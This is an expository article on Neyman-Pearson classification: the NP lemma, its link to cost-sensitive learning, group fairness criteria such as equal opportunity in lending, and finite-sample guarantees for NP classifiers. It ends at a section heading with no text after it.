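# Neyman-Pearson classification and its use in building fair classifiers

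## What is Neyman-Pearson classification, and what does group fairness ask of a classifier?

Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification is a way to build a classifier, a rule that sorts cases into two classes, when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. The user sets a limit on how often the worse mistake may happen, and the method looks for the rule within that limit that makes the other mistake least often. The idea comes from the theory of hypothesis testing that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. Machine learning researchers took it up in the early 2000s, and some have since combined it with the requirement that a classifier make its mistakes equally often in different social groups.

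Suppose a bank has to decide on loan applications. Some applicants would default (class 0) and the others would repay (class 1, the outcome that individuals want). A statistical model usually gives an applicant with features $x$ a score $s(x)$, such as the American FICO credit score, rather than a yes or no. A higher score means that repayment is more likely. The bank approves the applicant if $s(x) > t$, where $t$ is a threshold, and refuses otherwise. We write $\phi(x) = 1$ for approval and $\phi(x) = 0$ for refusal.

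Such a rule $\phi$ can go wrong in two ways. The type I error is the probability that an applicant who would default gets a loan, and the type II error is the probability that a good payer gets a refusal:

$$R_0(\phi) = P(\phi(X) = 1 \mid Y = 0), \qquad R_1(\phi) = P(\phi(X) = 0 \mid Y = 1).$$

Each rate is calculated within a single class. A type I error of 5% means that the bank approves one defaulter in twenty, not that one loan in twenty defaults. If the bank raises the threshold, the type I error falls and the type II error rises.

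Both are population errors, meaning rates over everyone the bank could ever meet, so they can't be observed directly. The bank can only compute the empirical error on a sample. If its files hold 200 past defaulters and the rule would have approved 14 of them, the empirical type I error is 7%. This number varies by chance from sample to sample. For a rule whose population error is exactly 7%, the empirical error on 200 defaulters would commonly fall anywhere from about 3% to 11%.

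### Why a low overall error can hide a bad classifier

Most classification methods minimise the overall error, the probability of any mistake at all. With $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ for the shares of the two classes in the population, this is

$$R(\phi) = \pi_0 R_0(\phi) + \pi_1 R_1(\phi).$$

The weights are class frequencies, so errors on a rare class add little to the overall error, however serious they are. *A Plug-in Approach to Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Tong, 2013) gives a stylised medical example in which malignant tumours are class 0 and make up 0.1% of all tumours. A detector that misses half of the malignant tumours and wrongly flags 1% of the benign ones has an overall error of $0.001 \times 0.5 + 0.999 \times 0.01$, or about 1%. A doctor who called every tumour benign would have a lower error, 0.1%. Real data can be similarly imbalanced. The credit card records analysed in *Imbalanced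 classification* (Feng, Zhou and Tong, 2020) contain 492 frauds among 284,807 transactions, so a rule that approves every transaction is wrong 0.17% of the time.

The problem also arises with less extreme rarity. *A survey on Neyman-Pearson classification and suggestions for future research* (Tong, Feng and Zhao, 2016) compared methods on the gene expression profiles of 246 children with neuroblastoma, 56 of them at high risk. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, penalised logistic regression classified 52.9% of the high-risk patients as low-risk and 10.3% of the low-risk patients as high-risk. A classifier built on the NP principle missed only 3.8% of the high-risk patients, but it wrongly flagged 76.1% of the low-risk ones. Weighting these figures by the patients' shares in the data gives an overall error of about 20% for logistic regression and about 60% for the NP classifier. Overall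 error therefore favours logistic regression, even though it misses about half of the high-risk patients. Whether a test that flags three quarters of the low-risk patients is of much use depends on what a false alarm leads to.

Better modelling reduces the trade-off between the two errors but seldom removes it. The overall error is a weighted average of the two, so if no classifier gets below 10% overall, none can have both errors below 10%, and somebody has to choose which one to reduce.

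### The Neyman-Pearson problem and its solution

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, compared the choice to that of a court, which may convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one. Which is worse depends on the punishment, on the danger from released criminals and on the ethics of the day. Mathematics can show how to control the two risks, they wrote, but the balance between them "must be left to the investigator". Their own procedure was to fix the chance of one error at a low level and then make the chance of the other as small as possible. Written for classifiers, with a limit $\alpha$ that the user chooses, this is the NP problem:

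$$\text{minimise } R_1(\phi) \text{ over all rules } \phi \text{ with } R_0(\phi) \le \alpha.$$

The condition $R_0(\phi) \le \alpha$ is called the NP constraint. A rule that solves the problem is called the oracle classifier because finding it requires knowing exactly how the features are distributed in each class.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the form of the solution. Let $f_0$ and $f_1$ be the probability densities of the features among defaulters and among good payers, and let $L(x) = f_1(x)/f_0(x)$ be the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more typical the features $x$ are of a good payer than of a defaulter. Let $c$ be the number for which exactly a share $\alpha$ of defaulters have $L(X) > c$. The lemma states that the rule "approve if $L(x) > c$" has the smallest type II error of all rules whose type I error is at most $\alpha$.

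The result is intuitive. The bank wants to approve as many good payers as it can without exceeding a fixed limit on defaulters. Approving applicants of type $x$ uses up the limit in proportion to $f_0(x)$ and adds good payers in proportion to $f_1(x)$, so the bank should start with the applicants who have the highest ratio $f_1(x)/f_0(x)$ and stop when it reaches the limit.

The proof takes a few lines. Let $A$ be the set of applicants that the likelihood ratio rule approves and $B$ the set that some rival rule approves, where the rival also keeps its type I error at or below $\alpha$. Write $P_0(A)$ for the share of all defaulters who fall in $A$, and $P_1(A)$ for the share of all good payers who do. Applicants in both sets get a loan either way, so only the applicants on whom the rules disagree matter. Everyone in $A$ but not in $B$ has a ratio above $c$, hence $P_1(A \setminus B) \ge c\,P_0(A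 \setminus B)$. Everyone in $B$ but not in $A$ has a ratio of at most $c$, hence $P_1(B \setminus A) \le c\,P_0(B \setminus A)$. And because $P_0(A) = \alpha \ge P_0(B)$, taking away the common part leaves $P_0(A \setminus B) \ge P_0(B \setminus A)$. Together,

$$P_1(A \setminus B) \;\ge\; c\,P_0(A \setminus B) \;\ge\; c\,P_0(B \setminus A) \;\ge\; P_1(B \setminus A).$$

Adding the common part $P_1(A \cap B)$ to both ends gives $P_1(A) \ge P_1(B)$, so the likelihood ratio rule approves at least as many good payers as the rival. Neyman and Pearson originally made essentially this argument for two regions of equal type I error.

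If many applicants share the same ratio, there may be no cut-off $c$ at which the bank approves exactly a fraction $\alpha$ of defaulters. In the full lemma, the bank then decides the tied cases at random. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 5%, and that 3% of defaulters lie above the cut-off and another 4% exactly on it. The bank approves everyone above the cut-off and a random half of those on it.

The lemma also explains why ordinary scores can serve. The probability that an applicant with features $x$ repays is

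$$\eta(x) = \frac{\pi_1 L(x)}{\pi_0 + \pi_1 L(x)},$$

which rises whenever $L(x)$ rises. A threshold on the repayment probability is therefore a threshold on the likelihood ratio under another name, and a model that estimates the probability well, such as a good logistic regression, ranks applicants in nearly the right order. What remains is to find the right cut-off.

### A worked example

Tong, Feng and Zhao illustrate the difference with a single score. The score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written $N(0,1)$, in class 0 and $N(2,1)$ in class 1. The two classes are equally common. The likelihood ratio $L(x) = e^{2x-2}$ increases with $x$, so the best rules put a threshold on the score.

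With equal classes the overall error is smallest where the ratio equals 1, at the score 1. Both errors are then 0.159. A bank that can tolerate a type I error of only 0.05 has to move the threshold to 1.645, the point that 5% of class 0 exceed. The type II error rises to 0.361, so the bank now refuses more than a third of its good payers, and the overall error goes up from 0.159 to 0.206. Further tightening gets expensive:

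| Limit on type I error | Threshold on the score | Type II error | Likelihood ratio at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.159 | 1.000 | 0.159 | 1.0 |
| 0.10 | 1.282 | 0.236 | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 1.645 | 0.361 | 3.6 |
| 0.01 | 2.326 | 0.628 | 14.2 |

No rule that uses this score can improve on these type II errors, since the lemma covers all such rules. When the features separate the classes poorly, even the best rule has a large type II error under a strict limit. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) shows this on COMPAS, a much-studied set of records on criminal defendants and whether they reoffended. The paper lowers both error rates among the decided cases by letting the classifier leave other cases undecided.

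### Pricing the errors instead of limiting one

The older and more common way to treat errors unequally is cost-sensitive learning. The user states what each mistake costs, say $C_0$ for a loan to a defaulter and $C_1$ for the refusal of a good payer, and the classifier minimises the expected cost per applicant:

$$C_0 \pi_0 R_0(\phi) + C_1 \pi_1 R_1(\phi).$$

The best rule follows applicant by applicant. Approving people with features $x$ costs in proportion to $C_0 \pi_0 f_0(x)$, and refusing them costs in proportion to $C_1 \pi_1 f_1(x)$. The bank should approve when refusal would be the dearer of the two, that is, when

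$$L(x) > \frac{C_0 \pi_0}{C_1 \pi_1}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \eta(x) > \frac{C_0}{C_0 + C_1}.$$

This is again a threshold on the likelihood ratio, so costs and limits lead to the same family of rules, and anyone who knows the distributions can translate between them. A cost ratio fixes the cut-off $c = C_0\pi_0/(C_1\pi_1)$, which fixes the type I error as the share of class 0 with a likelihood ratio above $c$. Conversely, a limit $\alpha$ fixes the cut-off, which fixes the cost ratio. As long as the likelihood ratio varies smoothly, without ties or gaps, each cost ratio matches exactly one $\alpha$. The last column of the table gives the matching cost ratios for the worked example, where the classes are equally common. A bank that caps its type I error at 0.05 behaves as if a default hurt it 3.6 times as much as a lost customer. With a cap of 0.01, the figure is 14 times.

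This equivalence weakens one popular argument for NP classification, that many costs are hard or even improper to state. *Tightening Control in Neyman--Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) mentions the anxiety and pain that errors in disease screening cause, and Tong thinks it morally inappropriate to apply the usual cost-benefit analysis to a missed cancer. Yet a hospital that sets a limit has, in effect, accepted an exchange rate between missed cancers and false alarms without writing it down. The better argument for a limit is practical, that people can often say what limit they want when they cannot say what an error costs. In *A Neyman-Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning*, Scott and Nowak (2004) give the example of a system that flags suspicious activity on a computer network. The limited error there is the false alarm, and the operator can set $\alpha$ so that the number of alarms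 matches the staff available to check them. For lending, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023) argue in *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* that policy can guide the choice of a risk limit more easily than the choice of costs, and they report that several loan companies already use the NP approach. Where both mistakes cost money and the bank knows roughly how much, assigning costs to them seems more natural.

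The translation also depends on knowing the distributions, which nobody does in practice. To learn which $\alpha$ a given cost ratio produces, the bank would have to compute the share of all defaulters above the cut-off, but it has only a sample of them. The common workaround is to try many cost ratios and keep one whose empirical type I error falls just under the limit. Li, Tong and Li (2020), in *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification*, tested this on simulated data with 30 features and 1,000 training cases. They trained classifiers with type I error costs from 0.51 to 0.99 (the two error costs add up to 1), kept the one with the smallest cost that met a limit of 0.1 on held-out data, and measured its population type I error on a million fresh cases. They repeated this 200 times for each of four classification methods on three kinds of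 data. The violation rate, which is the share of runs in which the population type I error exceeded 0.1, ranged from 0% to 82.5% and was above 20% in eight of the twelve settings. It was highest for gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, on normally distributed data.

When a classifier's sample error is just under the limit, that may be luck, and Tong, Feng and Zhao put the chance that its population error is over the limit at close to one half. Reliably keeping the population error under the limit requires a stricter threshold than the sample alone suggests, with a margin that depends on the sample size.

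Li and colleagues found an exact translation that does not require known distributions, but it only goes from an NP classifier to a cost-sensitive one. Suppose the bank has already used an NP method to choose a threshold $t$ on the estimated repayment probability. A cost-sensitive rule that uses the same estimates, with costs $t$ for the type I error and $1 - t$ for the type II error, then makes the same decision on every applicant. The bank needs the NP classifier before it can work out the costs, so the result does not help anyone choose costs in advance.

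### Why class frequencies drop out

The NP problem does not depend on the class shares $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$, because $R_0$ and $R_1$ both condition on the true class. The oracle depends only on $f_0$, $f_1$ and $\alpha$. Neyman and Pearson similarly noticed that when one rejection region is best against every alternative, knowing the exact prior probabilities of the hypotheses would not lead to a better one.

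In the worked example, suppose the share of defaulters among applicants drops from one half to one tenth, while defaulters and good payers each look as they did before. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the NP threshold stays at 1.645. A bank that instead keeps a cost ratio of 3.6 should lower its threshold to about 0.55, and will then lend to 29% of defaulters instead of 5%. Neither bank is making a mistake. When there are fewer defaulters, lending to a larger fraction of them costs less than it would have before, so the cost-sensitive rule allows it, whereas the NP rule keeps the 5% limit however many defaulters there are.

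Scott and Nowak count this insensitivity to class shares as a clear advantage, because the shares in training data are often wrong. Patients at a cancer research centre are ill far more often than the public, and engineers who want data on machine failures may have to break machines on purpose. A method that takes its class weights from such samples will get them wrong. The insensitivity protects against a change in the mix of classes, but not against a change in the characteristics of defaulters themselves.

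The same feature means that capping the type I error does not cap the share of a bank's approved loans that default. With the threshold at 1.645, about 7% of approved loans default when half of the applicants are defaulters, and about 0.9% do when a tenth are. A bank whose regulator watches the default rate of its portfolio therefore has to take class frequencies into account.

### What group fairness asks

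The errors can still fall mostly on one part of the population, even if the model leaves out sex or race. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) observe in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that other features tend to encode the missing one. Group fairness criteria instead apply to the classifier's results, and require some rate to be the same in each group defined by a protected attribute $S$, here groups $a$ and $b$. Let $R_0^a$ and $R_1^a$ be the type I and type II errors among the members of group $a$, and define $R_0^b$ and $R_1^b$ in the same way for group $b$.

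| Criterion | What must be equal in the two groups | Condition | Usual name of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | the share of all applicants who get a loan | $P(\phi = 1 \mid S = a) = P(\phi = 1 \mid S = b)$ | acceptance rate |
| Equal opportunity (EO) | the share of good payers who get a refusal | $R_1^a = R_1^b$ | false negative rate; one minus it is the true positive rate |
| Predictive equality | the share of defaulters who get a loan | $R_0^a = R_0^b$ | false positive rate; one minus it is the true negative rate |
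| Equalized odds | both shares | $R_0^a = R_0^b$ and $R_1^a = R_1^b$ | false positive and false negative rates |

The names in the last column apply only when class 1 is the "positive" class. Doctors usually call the disease positive, so when the sick are class 0, a type I error is a false negative. Fan and colleagues avoid the terms for this reason. Demographic parity is also called statistical parity, for instance in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018). That paper's other criteria include predictive value parity, which requires that both the share of approved applicants who repay and the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted be equal across groups.

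Hardt and colleagues introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity as alternatives to demographic parity. They object that demographic parity lets a bank choose borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the acceptance rates match, and that it can rule out perfect decisions. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants in group $a$ would repay, and 500 of 1,000 in group $b$. A bank that foresaw every outcome would accept 80% of group $a$ and 50% of group $b$, which violates demographic parity. To equalize the rates at 65%, for example, it would have to refuse 150 applicants in group $a$ who would repay and lend to 150 in group $b$ who would default. Perfect prediction always satisfies equalized odds and equal opportunity, because its error rates are zero in both groups.

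Equal opportunity, the weaker of these two demands, requires that people who would repay their loans have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. It doesn't restrict how the bank treats people who would default. It also treats the outcome labels as correct, although a bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Hardt and colleagues also prove that all such criteria, because they depend only on the joint statistics of decision, outcome and group, cannot distinguish situations that produce the same statistics in different ways, even when people would judge one fair and the other unfair.

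Fan and colleagues give an example in which one classifier nearly meets one fairness criterion while clearly violating others. In group $a$ the score follows $N(0,1)$ for defaulters and $N(4,1)$ for good payers. In group $b$ the means are the same but the standard deviation is 3, so the score is much noisier. Defaulters and good payers are equally common in each group, and the groups are the same size. The NP oracle for $\alpha = 0.1$ uses a single threshold, 2.56, for both groups. It refuses 7.5% of the good payers in group $a$ and 31.6% of those in group $b$, a gap of 24 percentage points that violates equal opportunity. It also lends to 0.5% of the defaulters in group $a$ and 19.7% of those in group $b$, so predictive equality and equalized odds fail too. Yet it accepts 46.5% of group $a$ and 44.1% of group $b$, so a check of acceptance rates alone would find almost no disparity.

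No classifier trained on a finite sample will make two population error rates exactly equal, so Fan and colleagues, following earlier work, relax equal opportunity to a tolerance. They define the type II disparity $L_1(\phi) = |R_1^a(\phi) - R_1^b(\phi)|$ and require $L_1(\phi) \le \varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$. With this requirement next to the NP constraint the problem becomes

$$\text{minimise } R_1(\phi) \text{ over all rules } \phi \text{ with } R_0(\phi) \le \alpha \text{ and } L_1(\phi) \le \varepsilon,$$

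which they call the NP-EO problem. In lending, the bank would choose $\alpha$ according to the risk it can bear, and regulation or social norms would set $\varepsilon$. For the two groups just described, a common threshold of 2.56 meets a limit of $\alpha = 0.1$ but not a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The bank has to give each group a threshold of its own, and a generalised form of the Neyman-Pearson lemma determines where the two should lie.

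## How close to the best classifier can one get from a finite sample?

A classifier that a bank learns from its files can fall short of the oracle in two ways. It may lend to more than a share $\alpha$ of defaulters, or it may refuse more good payers than the limit requires. An unlucky sample can mislead any method, so a method can at best make the first failure rare.

Researchers therefore judge an NP method by two criteria. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training sample, the learned classifier $\hat\phi$ should have $R_0(\hat\phi) \le \alpha$. Its excess type II error $R_1(\hat\phi) - R_1(\phi^*)$, where $\phi^*$ is the oracle, should also shrink towards zero at a known rate as the sample grows. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2015) call these the NP oracle inequalities in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings*. Meeting both at once is surprisingly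 hard, though either is easy to meet alone, the first by refusing everyone and the second by approving everyone.

### Counting errors on the sample

The obvious method is to fix a set $H$ of candidate rules, count each rule's errors on the sample, and pick the rule with the lowest empirical type II error among those whose empirical type I error is within the limit. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. Cannon, Howse and colleagues (2002), who began the theory of NP classification at Los Alamos National Laboratory, made one change to it. They relaxed the limit by a small slack:

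$$\min_{\phi \in H} \hat R_1(\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat R_0(\phi) \le \alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon_0,$$

where the hats mark empirical errors.

Loosening the limit on the empirical type I error to $\alpha + \varepsilon_0/2$ keeps sampling error from ruling out the best rule. Let $h^*$ be the best rule in $H$ with a population type I error of at most $\alpha$. Suppose the sample is large enough that, for every rule in $H$ at once, the empirical type I error is within $\varepsilon_0/2$ of the population error, and the empirical type II error is within $\varepsilon_1/2$. Then $h^*$ has an empirical type I error of at most $\alpha + \varepsilon_0/2$, so it remains a candidate. The chosen rule has an empirical type II error no higher than that of $h^*$, so its population type II error is at most $R_1(h^*) + \varepsilon_1$. Its population type I error is at most $\alpha + \varepsilon_0$.

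How large a sample this takes depends on how varied the rules in $H$ are. The usual measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $V$, the largest number of points that the rules in $H$ can label in every possible way. Thresholds on a single score have $V = 1$, because no threshold approves the lower of two scores and refuses the higher. Rules that draw a straight line through the plane of two features have $V = 3$. For $n_0$ defaulters and $n_1$ good payers, the probability that the chosen rule misses either target is at most

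$$8\,n_0^V e^{-n_0\varepsilon_0^2/128} + 8\,n_1^V e^{-n_1\varepsilon_1^2/128}.$$

The exponentials eventually outweigh the powers, so the method works for any distributions given enough data. But for linear rules on two features ($V=3$) and a slack of $\varepsilon_0 = 0.05$, the first term falls to 0.05 only when the bank has about 2.5 million defaulters on file. Even then, a bank that set $\alpha$ at 5% knows only that its type I error is probably below 10%. The bound has to hold for the worst distribution and its constants are loose, so the method will usually do much better on real data. The bound is therefore a poor guide to how much data a bank needs.

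Scott and Nowak tightened this analysis by letting the slack depend on the sample:

$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{128\,\frac{V\log n_j + \log(8/\delta_j)}{n_j}}, \qquad j = 0, 1.$$

With more defaulters on file, the bank must bring the empirical error closer to $\alpha$. The new analysis improves most on the original one when the numbers of defaulters and good payers are random, as they are when a bank simply collects past loans. In this setting, with $V=1$, equally common classes, both slacks at 0.2 and a failure probability of 0.1 for each class, the original analysis required about 2.9 million examples and the new one requires about 97,000.

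Restricting $H$ to a finite list of rules reduces the number of examples needed much more. With 65,536 rules, the same targets take only 1,409 examples, half from each class. But a slack of 0.2 is useless to a lender, and at a slack of 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.05, the same formula requires roughly 11,800 defaulters. Scott and Nowak also bound the type I error averaged over training samples. With 1,000 class 0 examples and 256 candidate rules, a user has to set $\alpha$ to 4.3% to guarantee that this average is at most 20%.

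### Letting the set of rules grow

A fixed set $H$ rarely contains the oracle. Enlarging $H$ makes it more likely to contain a rule close to the oracle, but also makes it more likely that a bad rule does well on the sample by chance. Scott and Nowak adapted a standard compromise, structural risk minimisation. The user takes sets $H_1, H_2, \dots$ of increasing richness, finds the best candidate in each by the method above, and chooses the one with the smallest sum of empirical type II error and a penalty that increases with the richness of its set.

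If the sets can approximate any oracle and grow slowly enough relative to the sample, the method is consistent, meaning that for every distribution, $R_0$ converges to $\alpha$ and $R_1$ to the oracle's type II error with probability 1. For example, one can divide the range of each of $d$ features into $k$ intervals and label each of the resulting $k^d$ cells "approve" or "refuse", as long as the number of cells grows more slowly than the sample. Ten features with ten intervals each already give ten billion cells, so consistency is of little practical use here.

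Any learning method, even a consistent one, converges arbitrarily slowly on some distributions, so a rate requires some assumption about the distribution. Scott and Nowak assumed that the oracle's boundary is not too jagged and that the density of class 1 is bounded. They used decision trees that may split a cell only at its midpoint along one feature. On average over training samples, the excess of type I error over $\alpha$ and the excess type II error are both at most of order $n^{-1/(d+1)}$, while no method can do better than $n^{-1/d}$. They report that a different penalty closes this gap up to a logarithmic factor. At the rate $n^{-1/(d+1)}$, halving the bound takes eight times as much data with two features and about 2,000 times as much with ten.

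### Why a stricter limit can backfire

All of these methods keep the type I error only below $\alpha + \varepsilon_0$. In *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011), Rigollet and Tong objected that this defeats the purpose of the NP approach, since a user who sets a limit of 5% wants the error to be no more than 5%. The natural fix is to impose an empirical limit somewhat below $\alpha$, but the argument for the relaxed method then no longer works. The best rule $h^*$ may have a type I error of exactly $\alpha$, in which case the stricter empirical limit will often exclude it, and the next best rule may not be nearly as good.

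Rigollet and Tong constructed a case where requiring a type I error strictly below the limit $\alpha$ leaves an excess type II error that more data cannot reduce. Applicants have one feature $x$, spread evenly between 0 and 1 among defaulters and good payers alike, so it carries no information. There are two base rules. One refuses everybody, and the other approves applicants with $x \le \alpha$. The bank may take any weighted vote of the two, but every such vote amounts to one rule or the other. Refusing everybody gives a type I error of 0 and a type II error of 1. The second rule gives a type I error of $\alpha$, which satisfies the limit, and a type II error of $1-\alpha$. If the bank demands a population type I error even slightly below $\alpha$, it has to refuse everybody, and the excess type II error is $\alpha$.

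The bank sees only the empirical error. For $\alpha \le 1/2$, an empirical limit below $\alpha$ leads to the bad rule with probability at least $\alpha$ or 1/4, whichever is smaller, at every sample size. A margin wide enough to guard against lucky samples almost always excludes the good rule. A different way of choosing between the two rules would not help. A sample cannot distinguish a distribution in which exactly a share $\alpha$ of defaulters have $x \le \alpha$ from one in which the share is slightly higher, and in the second case approving applicants with $x \le \alpha$ breaks the limit. So any method that respects the limit for all distributions must usually pick the bad rule in both cases.

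The example is contrived, and it works because no available rule has a type I error strictly between 0 and $\alpha$. A bank willing to approve applicants with $x \le \alpha$ at random, say 99 times in 100, would have a type I error just under the limit and lose almost nothing. Still, the example shows that no method can guarantee both aims for every set of rules and every distribution, so a method that achieves both needs assumptions or has to change the problem.

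### Replacing the error count by a convex loss

Rigollet and Tong changed the problem. Let $h(x)$, between $-1$ and 1, be a weighted vote of $M$ base classifiers, with approval when it is positive. Instead of counting approved defaulters, they average a loss $\ell(h(x))$ over all defaulters, where $\ell$ is convex and increasing with $\ell(0)=1$. The simplest choice is the hinge loss, $\ell(z) = 1+z$ on this range. An approved defaulter always incurs a loss of at least 1, so the average loss is never below the type I error. The method minimises the corresponding loss on good payers while keeping the average loss on the sampled defaulters below

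$$\alpha - \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{n_0}}, \qquad \kappa = 4\sqrt{2}\,S\sqrt{\log(2M/\delta)},$$

where $S$ is the steepest slope of $\ell$ (1 for the hinge loss). With probability at least $1-\delta$ the type I error is then at most $\alpha$ itself.

The smallest achievable type II loss is a convex function of the limit, which removes the sudden jump in the counterexample. If some vote still qualifies when the limit is tightened by $\nu_0$, then tightening it by a smaller amount $\nu$ raises the best type II loss by at most $\ell(1)\,\nu/(\nu_0-\nu)$. This bound goes to zero as the margin $\kappa/\sqrt{n_0}$ shrinks. Other things equal, the excess type II loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_0} + 1/\sqrt{n_1}$.

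With the hinge loss, 10 base classifiers and $\alpha = \delta = 0.05$, the constant $\kappa$ is about 13.8. The limit $\alpha - \kappa/\sqrt{n_0}$ is then positive only above about 77,000 defaulters, and the method cannot be used with fewer. The guarantee on type II loss needs at least sixteen times as many, more than 1.2 million. The hinge loss is also stricter than the error count. Keeping its average below 0.05 means that the average vote on defaulters must be below $-0.95$, where $-1$ is a unanimous vote to refuse.

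Rigollet and Tong acknowledge that their guarantee compares the classifier with the best one by the convex loss, which may not be the best by actual refusals of good payers. Part of the gap between the two does not vanish with more data, and they consider some such gap unavoidable if the limit is to be kept strictly. The approach remains in use. A proof in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025), for instance, controls the type II loss through the deviation in type I loss, and needs both the set of classifiers and the loss to be convex.

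### Estimating the likelihood ratio

The other way out is to assume something about the distributions. Since the oracle is a cut-off $c$ on the likelihood ratio $L(x)$, one can estimate the densities $f_0$ and $f_1$ and plug the estimates into the ratio. Tong did this with kernel density estimates, which are in effect smoothed histograms. The method uses one half of the class 0 sample, together with the class 1 sample, to estimate the ratio. The cut-off is then the smallest value that at most a share $\alpha - d_n$ of the other half exceeds, where $n$ is the size of that half and

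$$d_n = 2\sqrt{2\,\frac{\log(2en) + \log(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the type I error stays below $\alpha$, however bad the density estimates are. Bad estimates only raise the type II error. But for $\alpha = \delta = 0.05$, the second half alone must contain about 52,000 defaulters before the margin $d_n$ falls below $\alpha$.

An exact identity shows where the excess type II error comes from. Let $D$ be the set of applicants on whom the learned rule and the oracle disagree. Then

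$$R_1(\hat\phi) - R_1(\phi^*) = \int_D |L(x) - c|\, f_0(x)\,dx \;+\; c\,\bigl(\alpha - R_0(\hat\phi)\bigr).$$

The first term is the error added by ranking applicants wrongly, which is small when their ratio is close to the cut-off. The second is the unused part of the allowance multiplied by $c$. In the earlier example with two normal distributions, where $c$ is 3.6 at a 5% limit, a classifier that uses only 4 points of its 5-point allowance has a type II error of 40.2% instead of 36.1%. A cautious margin therefore raises the type II error most when the limit is strict. Zhao and colleagues also used this decomposition, and it still appears in recent proofs such as the one in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (2025), which deals with features arranged in multi-dimensional arrays.

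To turn the identity into a rate, Tong assumes smooth densities and two conditions on how many defaulters have a ratio near the cut-off. Under the margin assumption there are not too many, at most a constant times $t^{a}$ within a distance $t$ of $c$, so that few applicants are easy to misplace. The detection condition requires that there are not too few, at least a constant times $t^{b}$, so that a sample can locate the cut-off. If the densities have smoothness $\beta$ (roughly, the number of derivatives) and there are $d$ features, the excess type II error is, with high probability, at most a constant times

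$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{\min\left(\frac12,\ \frac{1+a}{2b},\ \frac{\beta(1+a)}{2\beta+d}\right)} + \left(\frac{\log n_1}{n_1}\right)^{\frac{\beta(1+a)}{2\beta+d}}.$$

For $\beta=2$ and $a=1$, the exponent on the class 1 sample size is 2/3 with two features and 1/6 with twenty. Ignoring the logarithm, halving that term takes about 3 times as much class 1 data with two features and 64 times as much with twenty. This is consistent with Rigollet and Tong's counterexample, because the ratio there is 1 for everybody and the margin assumption fails. Tong warns that it would be unfair to call plug-in methods better than empirical risk minimisation on this evidence, since plug-in methods restrict the distributions while empirical risk minimisation restricts the rules.

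Zhao and colleagues extended the approach to data with thousands of features. They first discard features that look the same in both classes, then make the Naive Bayes assumption that the rest are independent within each class. The likelihood ratio becomes a product of one-feature ratios, and the exponent $\beta(1+a)/(2\beta+d)$ improves to $\beta(1+a)/(2\beta+1)$, however many features there are. The number of relevant features still enters as a factor, and if features are strongly dependent the classifier will converge to the wrong ratio. They also set the cut-off at a ranked score from held-out class 0 cases, which takes far less data than Tong's margin, but their theory still assumes at least $4/(\alpha\delta)$ such cases, or 1,600 at the usual 5% levels. In the neuroblastoma comparison described earlier, the training sample had 41 high-risk patients and only 21 of them were available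 for the cut-off, so the theorem does not cover the low type I error observed there.

They needed only half of Tong's detection condition, the part above the cut-off, and argue that some such condition is necessary. They reason that if no defaulter had a ratio between $c$ and $c + t$, a sample could not distinguish one cut-off in this gap from another, and the bank might lose the good payers who fall there. But the share of good payers in any band of ratios equals the average ratio in the band times the share of defaulters in it, so a gap without defaulters has no good payers either. The condition seems to matter more for the speed of convergence that these proofs establish than for convergence itself.

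### How fast any method can be

The rates so far are upper bounds for particular methods. In *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, Kalan and Kpotufe (2024) asked how small an excess over the best rule in a given set $H$ the best possible method could guarantee if nothing is known about the distributions. Up to logarithmic factors, the answer depends on whether $H$ "separates three points". It does if, for some three applicants, $H$ contains one rule that approves only the second and another that approves only the third.

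Suppose first that the distribution of class 0 is known and $\alpha$ is below 1/2. If $H$ separates three points, then for some class 0 distribution even the best method has a worst-case excess type II error of order $\sqrt{V/n_1}$. If it does not, this excess is of order $V/n_1$ or exactly zero. For $V = 1$ and $n_1 = 10{,}000$ good payers, these orders are 0.01 and 0.0001. By contrast, in ordinary classification, which minimises overall error, the guarantee that holds for all distributions is never better than order $1/\sqrt{n}$ unless $H$ has only one rule.

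When two rules each approve people whom the other refuses, the bank must estimate which of these two groups contains more good payers, and such estimates are off by about $1/\sqrt{n_1}$. When $H$ does not separate three points, the rules that meet the limit are nested, so each approves everyone that a stricter one approves. A more lenient rule then never has a higher type II error, so the bank should take the most lenient rule the limit allows. If such a rule exists, the bank needs no data on good payers. The rate $V/n_1$ arises when there is no most lenient rule. This can happen with thresholds if many defaulters share exactly the same score, because the threshold can approach that score from above but not reach it.

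Every set with $V \ge 3$ separates three points, including linear rules on two or more features, but thresholds on one fixed score do not. The rate compares a classifier only with the best rule in $H$, so a fast rate does not mean the classifier is good. If a bank fixes a poor score in advance, its classifier will converge quickly to a poor rule.

When the bank knows class 0 only from a sample, a similar division holds, but Kalan and Kpotufe let the learner exceed the limit by a slack $\varepsilon_0$, as Cannon and colleagues did. They assume the class 0 sample is large enough for that slack, which requires at most on the order of $(V + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon_0^2$ points, up to logarithmic factors. Their result therefore leaves open how much worse the learner does under a strict limit.

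### Why learned linear rules exceed the limit on average

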